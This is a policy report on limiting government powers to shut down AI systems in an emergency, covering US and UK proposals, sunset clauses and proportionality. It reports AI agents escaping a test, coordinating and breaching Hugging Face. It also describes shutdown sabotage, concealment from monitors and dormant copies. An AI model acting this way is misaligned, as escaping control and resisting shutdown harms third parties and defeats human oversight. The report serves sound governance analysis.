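# Limits on emergency powers to contain AI systems: expiry dates, proportionality, reporting, independent review and compensation

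## What emergency containment of an AI system involves, and what the limits are for

Emergency containment means stopping or restricting a running AI system from outside, because its developer cannot or will not do so in time. Measures range from slowing the system down to, at the most drastic, disconnecting data centres or parts of the internet. Governments would use them after a loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control and they cannot readily regain it. Lawmakers in Washington and advisers to the governor of California have proposed giving officials a standing authority, meaning a legal power granted in advance, to order such measures. As with any emergency power, officials may use it for the wrong purpose, too broadly or for too long.

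Experts have not agreed on a definition of loss of control, and the wording would determine when a legal power could be used. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the narrow definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, uses a broader definition, under which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

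An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts how some 1,200 AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped from a test at OpenAI. They found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet, where about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences. Oversight had plainly failed, but because a private company was able to end the attack, the incident doesn't seem to meet the narrow definition's standard of "extremely costly or impossible". A statute using that definition would probably have given officials no power to intervene.

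### What a government would order, and from whom

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests one device and one decision. A deployed agent depends on at least six things controlled by different firms, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running. The table follows his list.

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops producing output | The model's provider | Instructions it has already issued |
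| The agent loses access to its tools | The firm that deployed the agent | Retries, or the same task through another tool |
| The server running the agent's program shuts down | The deploying firm or a cloud operator | The same program, started again elsewhere |
| The model's servers stop answering requests | The model's provider | The agent's program, with commands already sent |
| The processors become unavailable | A chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying and not running them |
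| The electricity goes off | A utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, and perhaps corrupted logs |

No halt at any of these points recalls a message or reverses a payment that the agent has already made.

An official who wants an agent stopped therefore has to go through several companies, possibly in several countries. Someone has to decide the order of the halts and check that each has taken effect. This is done through a playbook, a plan agreed in advance that sets out who may order which measures, when and in what order. Perez gives the Conficker worm, malicious software that spread from November 2008, as an example of containment without legal compulsion. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, brought together antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers to contain the worm, and no member of the group could force another to act.

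The developer would usually act first. Under the California recommendations of November 2026, the state could use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

When the developer's efforts are not enough, Gruetzemacher would have governments target the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that an AI system needs to survive. At the top of his scale, for a system that actively resists, a government shuts down power and production and accepts catastrophic collateral damage (loss to people and firms that did not create the danger) to prevent human extinction or something comparable. He acknowledges that this damage could include the failure of life-support equipment. He treats removing the threat itself as a separate step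 after containment. A contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines, so a government that lifts its measures too early may face the same threat again.

### Why settle the authority in advance

The argument rests on the concern that AI emergencies could move faster than legislatures. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, particularly where many AI systems interact. On that view, an emergency could play out in minutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the main US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and was still in committee eighteen weeks later. Its rules would come due only 90 days after enactment. Guidance can be slow too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's technical committee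 on cybersecurity released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services by December 2024 and issued the official version in September 2025.

Some evidence also suggests that officials would be poorly prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) report in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that the exercises exposed a gap in knowledge about the consequences. They want technical staff and executives to agree on response protocols before an AI system crosses a critical threshold. Two exercises are limited evidence, but CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found a similar gap in the US government's AI Action Plan, which leaves questions about authorities open.

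Somani and colleagues describe in more detail what governments should plan. They find no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they note that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. Ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough to contain a system, and containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

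For detection, they advise governments to agree with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, share information more widely and track computing resources. For escalation, they recommend clear protocols and regular training exercises at the companies, protected channels for employees to raise the alarm, and coordination across sectors and borders. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents. For containment, they recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible measures and that governments help secure the model weights, the files of learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

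Nearly all of this concerns how to bring about a halt. The report's headline recommendations do not include expiry dates for government orders, review of those orders or compensation for bystanders. The reporting they call for covers AI incidents but not the government's use of its powers.

Perez's data give mixed support to the idea that legal authority alone would make AI systems easier to stop. He had two language models independently code some 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. No stop occurred in 972. In 632 of those, a stop was conceivable but something was missing: legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among agentic systems, however, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Perez calls this breakdown exploratory, and the agentic group is small and consists mostly of vehicles and robots, with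 only six software agents among the 30. He also warns that the overall figure depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The July incident also suggests that authority may not be enough. OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack to its own agents, and until then an official with full emergency powers would not have known which developer to address. A legal duty on companies to keep their systems stoppable and traceable may do more in the first hours than a power to give orders.

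### Abuse, overreach and persistence

Emergency containment can go wrong in three ways even when the danger is real and the authority to act exists. These need separate treatment because a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

Abuse means using a containment power for a purpose other than containment. A minister might cite a genuine incident at one AI company to take a competitor's service offline, or cut a region's internet access during protests by claiming that a rogue system is using the network. The safeguards against this are mandatory reporting while an order is in force and independent review afterwards by people who neither gave the order nor carried it out. These let outsiders compare the stated reason for an order with its actual use. They can't physically prevent abuse, so they deter only officials who expect somebody to act on the findings.

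Officials can overreach without any bad motive, by ordering a measure broader or harsher than the danger requires. This is easy to do with AI systems because the server that runs a dangerous agent may also run a hospital's booking system, and switching off the whole building is quicker than finding the right process. The safeguard is proportionality, which requires that a measure serve a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, go no further than needed and not do more harm than it prevents. Officials can do some of this reasoning beforehand by ranking measures in response tiers, each tied to a level of danger. Even a well-judged order will hurt some bystanders, and compensation is meant for them. It may also make governments choose measures more carefully, since a government that must pay for collateral damage has a reason to estimate it first.

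Persistence means that a measure stays in force after the danger has gone. Often nobody decides that it should, and the order stays in place because only lifting it carries a risk for the official who signs. A sunset clause ends the order, the authority or the statute on a set date unless someone renews it. Without one, a temporary power can become permanent law or pass into routine use, which is known as normalisation.

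The dormant copies Gruetzemacher describes make it hard to set an expiry date for containment powers. If a contained system can start up again when the measures relax, it is dangerous for the powers to expire before the threat has been removed. A sunset clause for AI containment therefore almost has to allow renewal, and how well it limits the powers depends on how hard they are to renew.

Limits that protect liberty don't always seem to reduce safety. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise severe measures when they expect the resulting harm to be manageable. He is writing about resilient food supplies and power grids, but the same reasoning applies to containing AI systems. An official may hesitate less over a 72-hour order with compensation than over an open-ended one.

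### The order, the authority and the statute

A limit can apply to an order, the standing authority or the statute, and people debating whether to "sunset" an emergency power often confuse the three. An order is one use of the power against a particular system, company, facility or network. The standing authority is the power itself, including the rules on who may give orders, what evidence they need and how severe the orders can be. The statute is the legislation that grants the authority, and it will usually do other things too, such as requiring developers to maintain a working shutdown mechanism.

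The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to an order, the statute or the authority to issue orders. A hypothetical statute might let a minister halt an AI service for seven days at a time and renew the halt by signature. The minister could then keep the service halted for 364 days with 52 consecutive orders, even though each order expires on schedule. If the legislature instead put a five-year limit on the statute and none on orders, an order from the first week could lawfully run until the fifth year. If only the authority to issue orders had a deadline, the minister could give no new orders after that date, but developers would still have to keep their systems stoppable because that duty rests on the statute.

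The other safeguards also belong either in the individual order or in the authority under which it is issued. Proportionality should be tested for each order because it depends on the facts of the incident. A limit on severity, such as a ban on cutting power supplies, should be set in the authority. A bystander's right to compensation is worth little unless the statute creates it.

Perez's own proposal would mainly let the responsible agency order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways between AI agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would name the activity, state its reasons, limit disruption to other users and lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. It would also set the conditions for resuming operation and say who may certify that the company has met them. Affected parties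 could get prompt review. Requiring the agency to show necessity again closes the loophole of the fifty-two signatures, at least if the reviewers take that requirement seriously.

### What existing law provides

Very little of this is law anywhere. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, regulations, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He chose instruments whose core task is to govern AI systems or services, so he left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law, and laws that prohibit particular outputs, such as intimate deepfakes. He does not claim to cover every jurisdiction, and he thinks the list is probably incomplete even by his own criterion.

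Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. That proportion understates how common such requirements are in law, because thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts individually, and twelve more are international texts, technical standards or corporate and voluntary frameworks. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen national and regional instruments contain a binding stop requirement.

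Perez also counts only three instruments that apply to a system in operation. The rest provide for measures such as suspending a service or, in California's case, revoking the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Of the three, the EU's act gives the power to private parties. The firm using a high-risk system must suspend its use in certain circumstances, and its human overseer must have a means of stopping the system, but no public authority may invoke either provision. Korea allows the head of any central administrative agency to demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, though Perez doubts that a power spread across the government could meet an emergency. Vietnam's agencies may require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident. No instrument in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors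 or the power supply, which are the targets in the more drastic containment plans.

None of the forty instruments fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again. The EU's act requires that a system come to rest in a "safe state" but doesn't define one, and the Chinese measures of 2026 require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. None specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Of all the gaps, this one most directly affects how long a halt persists, because an order with no stated condition for ending lasts as long as the official who gave it prefers.

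The survey covers AI law, but a government that needs to act quickly may use other powers. The United States has no AI-specific instrument that lets an official halt a running system, and in June 2026 it used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell which limits, if any, applied to it.

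## What the current shutdown proposals contain and leave out

Two proposals, neither of them law, would let a senior member of a government order a running AI system to stop. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12) for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) contains its wording. Both proposals require the government to report to legislators after an order, but neither sets an expiry date for orders or requires an independent review of whether an order was justified.

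| Safeguard | H.R. 9917 (United States) | NC12 (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of an order | None | None |
| Proportionality | Action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | No test |
| Response tiers | Homeland Security must consider a graded scheme when writing its rules | Shutdown only, of an AI system or a whole data centre |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps towards a debate in each House |
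| Independent review | None; an audit checks whether the company obeyed | None; a post-mortem covers the incident, not the order |
| Legal challenge | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | High Court, for enforcement steps only |
| Compensation | None | High Court may order it, for enforcement steps only |
| Conditions for restarting | None | The data centre must report the incident and act to prevent a repeat |

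### How an order under the American bill would work

The bill first requires large AI companies to be able to stop their models from producing output, cut off one suspicious account or every user, and shut their systems down. It applies to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who gives the orders, must every year update the definitions of the companies and systems covered, and can therefore widen or narrow the group of companies that may receive orders.

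The Secretary may give an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
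- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires harm. An AI agent that ignored an operator's instruction at a water company would seem to qualify even if nothing went wrong, and the Secretary could then order anything up to a full shutdown for every customer. The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate" to the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the damage an order does to other people.

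The trigger is narrow in that it excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

The bill describes measures of increasing severity: throttling a system (slowing its output, or limiting its users or computing power), disabling a single capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down. The measures also include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, when writing rules on what companies must be technically able to do. The bill does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure before ordering a harsher one.

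A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and activity records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The duty to preserve evidence is a strength, since Perez found that existing AI law has little on the subject. Homeland Security then inspects the company to verify compliance. The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The report doesn't have to estimate the harm to bystanders or state when the order will end, and the bill sets no deadline for sending it. Outsiders may have few other official sources, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

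A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must keep obeying the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, after which an unanswered request counts as refused. The company may also petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Both time limits run from the date of the order, but the order itself has no expiry date. Suppose an order is justified on the first day, the developer repairs the fault on day 80, and the Secretary leaves the order in place. By then the developer can no longer contest it through either of the bill's two routes. General administrative law may offer another, but the developer would have to keep the system off while it tried, since defying an emergency order can cost $20 million a day. A hospital that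 depended on the system could not use either of the bill's routes, because they are open only to the company that received the order.

### How the British clause would work

NC12 would allow the government to make regulations giving "last-resort powers" to the Secretary of State, a senior British minister, but would not itself create a shutdown power. The minister could use those powers if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines that risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The powers would apply whether the AI system acted on its own or a person used it as a weapon.

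The American bill's powers are easy to trigger and include a wide choice of measures. NC12 sets a much higher bar and allows only a shutdown, so a British minister would have no power under the clause to deal with a danger that was serious but not catastrophic. The minister could choose between shutting down one AI system and a whole data centre, but the clause gives no rule for choosing. Despite the name "last-resort", it doesn't require the minister to have tried or even considered anything milder.

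NC12 has stronger reporting requirements. The minister would have to put the order and the reasons for it before Parliament within seven days and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. The government would also have to report every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, but those reports would cover threats, not ministers' use of their powers.

The regulations would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. This is the nearest either text comes to a condition for ending an order, but it doesn't oblige the minister to lift the order once the operator has complied.

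An operator must receive written reasons and notice of its right to go to the High Court only when the minister uses the powers in subsection (6). An order to shut down under subsection (1) does not trigger this duty. Subsection (6) allows the minister to close premises, turn off systems or take any other necessary action on a reasonable belief that someone has committed, is committing or may be about to commit an offence under subsection (5). That offence is breaching the requirements on equipment, communication, exercises and post-mortems. The High Court may cancel the requirements or award compensation.

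So an operator whose building was closed because it never installed the equipment could ask for compensation, but one that had met every requirement and obeyed a shutdown order could not, at least under this clause. The compliant operator could presumably still seek judicial review, but that rarely leads to a payment. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described the plan as giving operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. That may have been the intention, but the clause provides neither the notice nor the challenge for a shutdown order.

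### The Lords version and the government's own powers

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. This version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers AI providers as well as data centres, so it could in principle reach a foreign company whose system many people in Britain use. It also adds prison terms of up to two years for breaching the preparatory requirements.

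Adding the penalties changed the numbering and left two cross-references wrong. The enforcement powers moved from subsection (6) to subsection (7), but the duty to give reasons still refers to powers under subsection (6), which now sets out the penalties. The High Court's power to award compensation likewise refers to an application under a subsection that no longer mentions one. Read literally, neither safeguard applies to anything. A court might well interpret the provisions as intended, and a drafter could easily correct them. But the compensation power is the only one in either country's text, and it covered the wrong case even before the renumbering.

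Clement-Jones also proposed a more graduated power in a separate amendment. It would let the government's AI Security Institute inspect advanced AI systems and require a provider to suspend or restrict one that failed its safety standards and posed a material risk to essential services. The government would have to make rules on notice, representations and appeals. The amendment sets no end date for a suspension, but it would provide many of the options short of shutdown that NC12 lacks.

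Stronger limits were already available in the same bill. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains government proposals for directions to organisations that use risky suppliers. A minister could order an operator of an essential service to stop using a product, or disable it, where the supplier's goods or services might threaten national security. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate to its aim. The government would have to publish a notice summarising each direction and its reasons, and report to Parliament every year on how many directions it had given, changed and withdrawn.

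These limits also have gaps. The government may omit from the notice anything that would harm national security, and it may forbid the recipient to disclose that the direction exists. In urgent cases, the regulations that list who can receive directions lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them, but the minister may then make new ones. This expiry rule does not cover the directions themselves. Even so, NC12's supporters could have copied the necessity and proportionality test almost word for word.

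### Shutdown powers that stay with the developer

An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have put developers in charge of shutting down their own models. Introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, it would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting the training of a model and the operation of every copy and derivative under their control. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would do this, and to take account of the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Firms renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

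S.B. 1047 gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown, although California's attorney general could have sought an injunction in court. Because a judge would normally have heard the case before the state compelled anything, the bill needed few of the safeguards missing from H.R. 9917. But this process would have been slower, and it relied on a developer's willingness to act against its own commercial interest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people used them and could give the public a false sense of security. The California recommendations of November 2026 go further than the bill by giving the state its own shutdown power.

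*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the 2025 paper on China, also starts with what developers do. Chinese authorities organise emergency management in four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. For AI, the paper proposes using frontier safety policies in the early phases. In these policies, developers commit to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and to prepare stronger measures for each level of danger. This supplies the tiers that NC12 lacks, but they apply to the company's preparations and don't limit what an official may order.

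### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly argue that governments lack a power they will need. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Lieu's argument that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so the federal government needs clear authority to shut down a rogue model. Clement-Jones believes the British government has no clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown, and in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* he describes his amendment as a democratically accountable safety net. Computer Weekly reported that Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaign group backing NC12, wrote on X that Britain isn't sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on a threat inside its borders.

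Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. Some evidence supports him. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), critics of the British plan note that some attacks by AI systems took months to discover and were largely over by then. A shutdown order would achieve little in such cases, though it could still help against a system that keeps running.

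Thierer also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well, and that a shutdown switch for communications technology raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The wording of H.R. 9917 strengthens this objection, because the same Secretary decides that an incident has occurred, chooses the measure and hears the first appeal, and the incident need not have harmed anyone. Supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it, partly because critics feared that central control would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

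His economic argument is weaker. Thierer expects companies to build to the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and the article likens the bill to the rules that held back America's commercial drone industry. But it describes those rules as imposing years of approvals and paperwork, whereas H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model. The article also reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

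The hardest objection for both countries is that a national shutdown power doesn't apply abroad. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The British government rejected the Lords amendment on similar grounds on 11 September 2026. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports a government spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

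That is true, but it addresses only part of the case for NC12. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Without foreign cooperation, his clause could stop an AI system in a London data centre from attacking British hospitals. It could not stop the same attack from a data centre in Virginia or prevent an American company from building a dangerous model. Arab48 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks shutdown switches are better than none but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

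### Where the texts stand

Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wants the House to pass H.R. 9917 before this Congress ends on 3 January. The bill is still with the Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to introduce it again, but he would be in a stronger position because Democrats will control the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post there.

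A newer House bill could limit what states may do in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could then struggle to collect the information it needs to use a shutdown power well. Trahan has since circulated a summary of a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but no bill text has followed. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

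In Britain, eleven MPs from several parties and one independent backed Sobel's clause, which came up for debate in the Commons on 16 June. The bill went to the Lords without it, and Clement-Jones raised his version in Grand Committee there on 1 September. A Grand Committee can change a bill only if nobody present objects, so an amendment the government opposes has to return at a later stage. Sobel was also planning a separate AI Security Bill, which would seek to halt the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

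The government has since proposed powers of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and consultation are to follow. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, what appears to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

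## Automatic expiry: how a sunset clause works and how to set one

Neither H.R. 9917 nor NC12 gives a shutdown order an end date. A sunset clause would add one. Its drafter has to decide the date, what expires then (the order, the standing authority or the statute), and who may renew it, by what majority, on what new evidence and how many times.

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary emergency regulations, but Parliament must approve them promptly. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed temporary emergency powers for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, with each renewal needing a larger majority than the last.

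| Design choice | Civil Contingencies Act | Ackerman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What expires | A set of emergency regulations | The state of emergency |
| Time before legislators must approve | Seven days after the regulations reach Parliament | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if not |
| Longest term after approval | 30 days from the making of the regulations | Two or three months, then two months at a time |
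| Who renews | The government, with the approval of both Houses | The legislature |
| Majority | Simple, every time | Simple at first, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent |
| New evidence | A fresh statement by the government | A report from a committee with an opposition majority |
| Number of renewals | No limit | No limit, if 80 per cent keep agreeing |

### The British model

The Act applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Its definition of an emergency covers disruption to communications, energy and health services. Regulations made under the Act can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning activities and empowering officials to give orders, so the government could plausibly use them to close a data centre running a dangerous AI system.

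Suppose a minister makes regulations on 1 June and puts them before Parliament on 2 June. They end after 8 June unless both Houses have approved them. With that approval, they can last until the end of 30 June. If Parliament is away, the Act requires it to meet within five days. The two Houses can also amend the regulations or end them early.

Renewal is easy by comparison. The government may make new regulations as soon as the old ones lapse, as often as it likes. Each time, it must declare that the measures are appropriate and proportionate to the emergency, but it could reuse the previous month's declaration with a new date. The main obstacle is that both Houses must vote again every month, and a government normally has a majority in the Commons but not in the Lords. The government can't use the regulations to extend the 30-day limit, because they may not amend the part of the Act that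 sets it.

The same Act gives ministers a lesser power to issue urgent directions to emergency services and other listed bodies. These directions lapse after 21 days, and the minister must revoke them sooner if reasonably practicable. An AI statute could copy both rules, so that officials treat the expiry date as a maximum and not as the normal length of an order.

A lapse does not undo what officials have already done under the regulations, and some measures to contain AI are irreversible. If an official orders a company to destroy a model's weights, an expiry date a week later does not help the company. An expiry date would therefore need to be paired with a duty to preserve the weights, such as the one in H.R. 9917. The UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* covers the whole Act, so the British terms may change.

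### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman thinks a simple majority for renewing emergency powers is too easy to keep. A governing party can win votes by presenting itself as the nation's protector, and repeated approval makes the emergency seem normal. Under his scheme, by about the seventh month, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency.

He expects the rising threshold to affect behaviour well before then. An executive that will need opposition votes later has a reason to use its powers mildly now. Legislators who are uneasy about the emergency can support it at first, when the public most wants reassurance, and later vote against it without looking weak.

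The scheme also deals with a loophole in the British Act. After an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls by one step every two months, so a government that loses a vote requiring 80 per cent can't declare another emergency the following week with 51 per cent.

Ackerman sees that the need for opposition votes would tempt the executive to hide its mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and give the committees complete and immediate access to documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary.

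A stricter option is to forbid renewal. Roman dictators served for at most six months and could not extend their terms, and Ackerman reports that none of about ninety broke this rule. He considers the Roman system impractical for modern governments. A ban on renewal is also hard to defend for AI, because dormant copies of a system might remain when the powers expire.

Ackerman's own scheme would need changes too. He designed it for attacks that frighten the public without threatening the state's survival, but an extreme loss of control over an AI system might threaten it. He also had national emergencies in mind, whereas an order under H.R. 9917 concerns one company. If Congress voted every two months on whether that company could sell its product, the company and its competitors would lobby hard. It may be better for a court to renew individual orders at short intervals and for Congress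 to vote on the standing authority.

### Why a deadline should change anything

Supporters of automatic expiry argue that officials rarely give up power unprompted. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* describes a "ratchet effect" in American history, in which hasty measures meant to be temporary last for years or decades. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen is less sure that legislatures cling to bad laws. Congress passed a bankruptcy act in 1800 with a five-year term, but repealed it after three years when it proved unpopular.

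Officials risk blame if they lift an order on an AI system too early, but the large companies that H.R. 9917 covers can afford lobbyists and lawyers who would press them to lift it. Officials would hear much less about orders against a small data centre or a foreign model with few local users, so an expiry date would probably matter most for those orders.

Another claim is that expiry by default shifts the burden of action from a law's opponents to its supporters. Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Because passing any law is so hard, that difference has large effects. Opponents of a permanent law must get a repeal through every stage of the legislative process, and blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. If the law has an end date, its supporters must instead get a renewal through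 every stage. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry used this argument to support an end date for a law taxing imports, since without one the president or a single house could block its repeal.

But a sunset clause shifts the burden onto those who want to keep an order only if renewing it takes some effort. Gersen is writing about legislatures, and a minister who can renew an order with a signature faces almost no obstacle. The bill in the US House of Representatives favours continuation, since a company's request for reconsideration counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond. Under a sunset clause, the order would end unless the Secretary acted to renew it.

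Gersen reasons that people will treat a ten-year law as permanent in its early years, whereas opponents of a three-year law will save their effort for the renewal. Short terms could therefore discourage legal challenges. A company facing a 30-day shutdown might decide not to sue, and then no court would consider whether the order was lawful.

Gersen also notes some anecdotal evidence that temporary laws are easier to pass. If officials order more shutdowns because each lasts only a week, the sunset clause will have made shutdowns shorter but overreach more common.

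The last claim is that a forced vote brings out information. Alexander Hamilton used this argument to defend the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for only two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army in public, and the opposition would draw attention to any excess. Gersen adds that later votes can draw on facts nobody had at the start, and that people often overestimate a new risk and calm down with time. A company that knows it will face the same legislators again also has a reason to be honest, because they can punish it later for hiding something.

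These benefits depend on legislators paying attention. Gersen concedes that better information may not help if legislators approve measures casually because the measures are temporary. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Experience supports some of this scepticism. From 1976 onwards, about half the American states passed laws that made agencies justify their existence periodically, and Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that these laws abolished only trivial regulations. Many other temporary laws have been extended repeatedly.

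This disagreement may partly be about who supplies the information. A minister's statement is unlikely to reveal much, but a committee of opponents with access to the documents might. In an AI emergency, the developer and the agency would hold nearly all the facts, so legislators would learn little from a vote unless independent experts could examine the system's records.

Gersen's reasoning supports temporary rules where the first decision may well be wrong. An order given in the first days of an AI incident fits that description, because officials may not even know whose system they are dealing with. A duty on developers to keep their systems stoppable doesn't depend on the facts of one incident, so the statute imposing it could reasonably last for years.

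### What sixty days of inertia cost

Governments can choose the length of an order by comparing the cost of each extra day with the loss that day can be expected to prevent. Suppose a shutdown costs companies and the public $50 million a day and guards against a single loss of $5 billion. Each extra day is worthwhile only if the chance that it prevents the loss exceeds 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $5 billion is $50 million.

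The chance that another day of shutdown prevents a loss is smaller than the chance that the system is still dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is still dangerous, and that a dangerous system left running would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 billion loss on any given day. Another day of shutdown then has a 0.4 per cent chance of preventing the loss. The extra day costs $50 million and has an expected benefit of $20 million.

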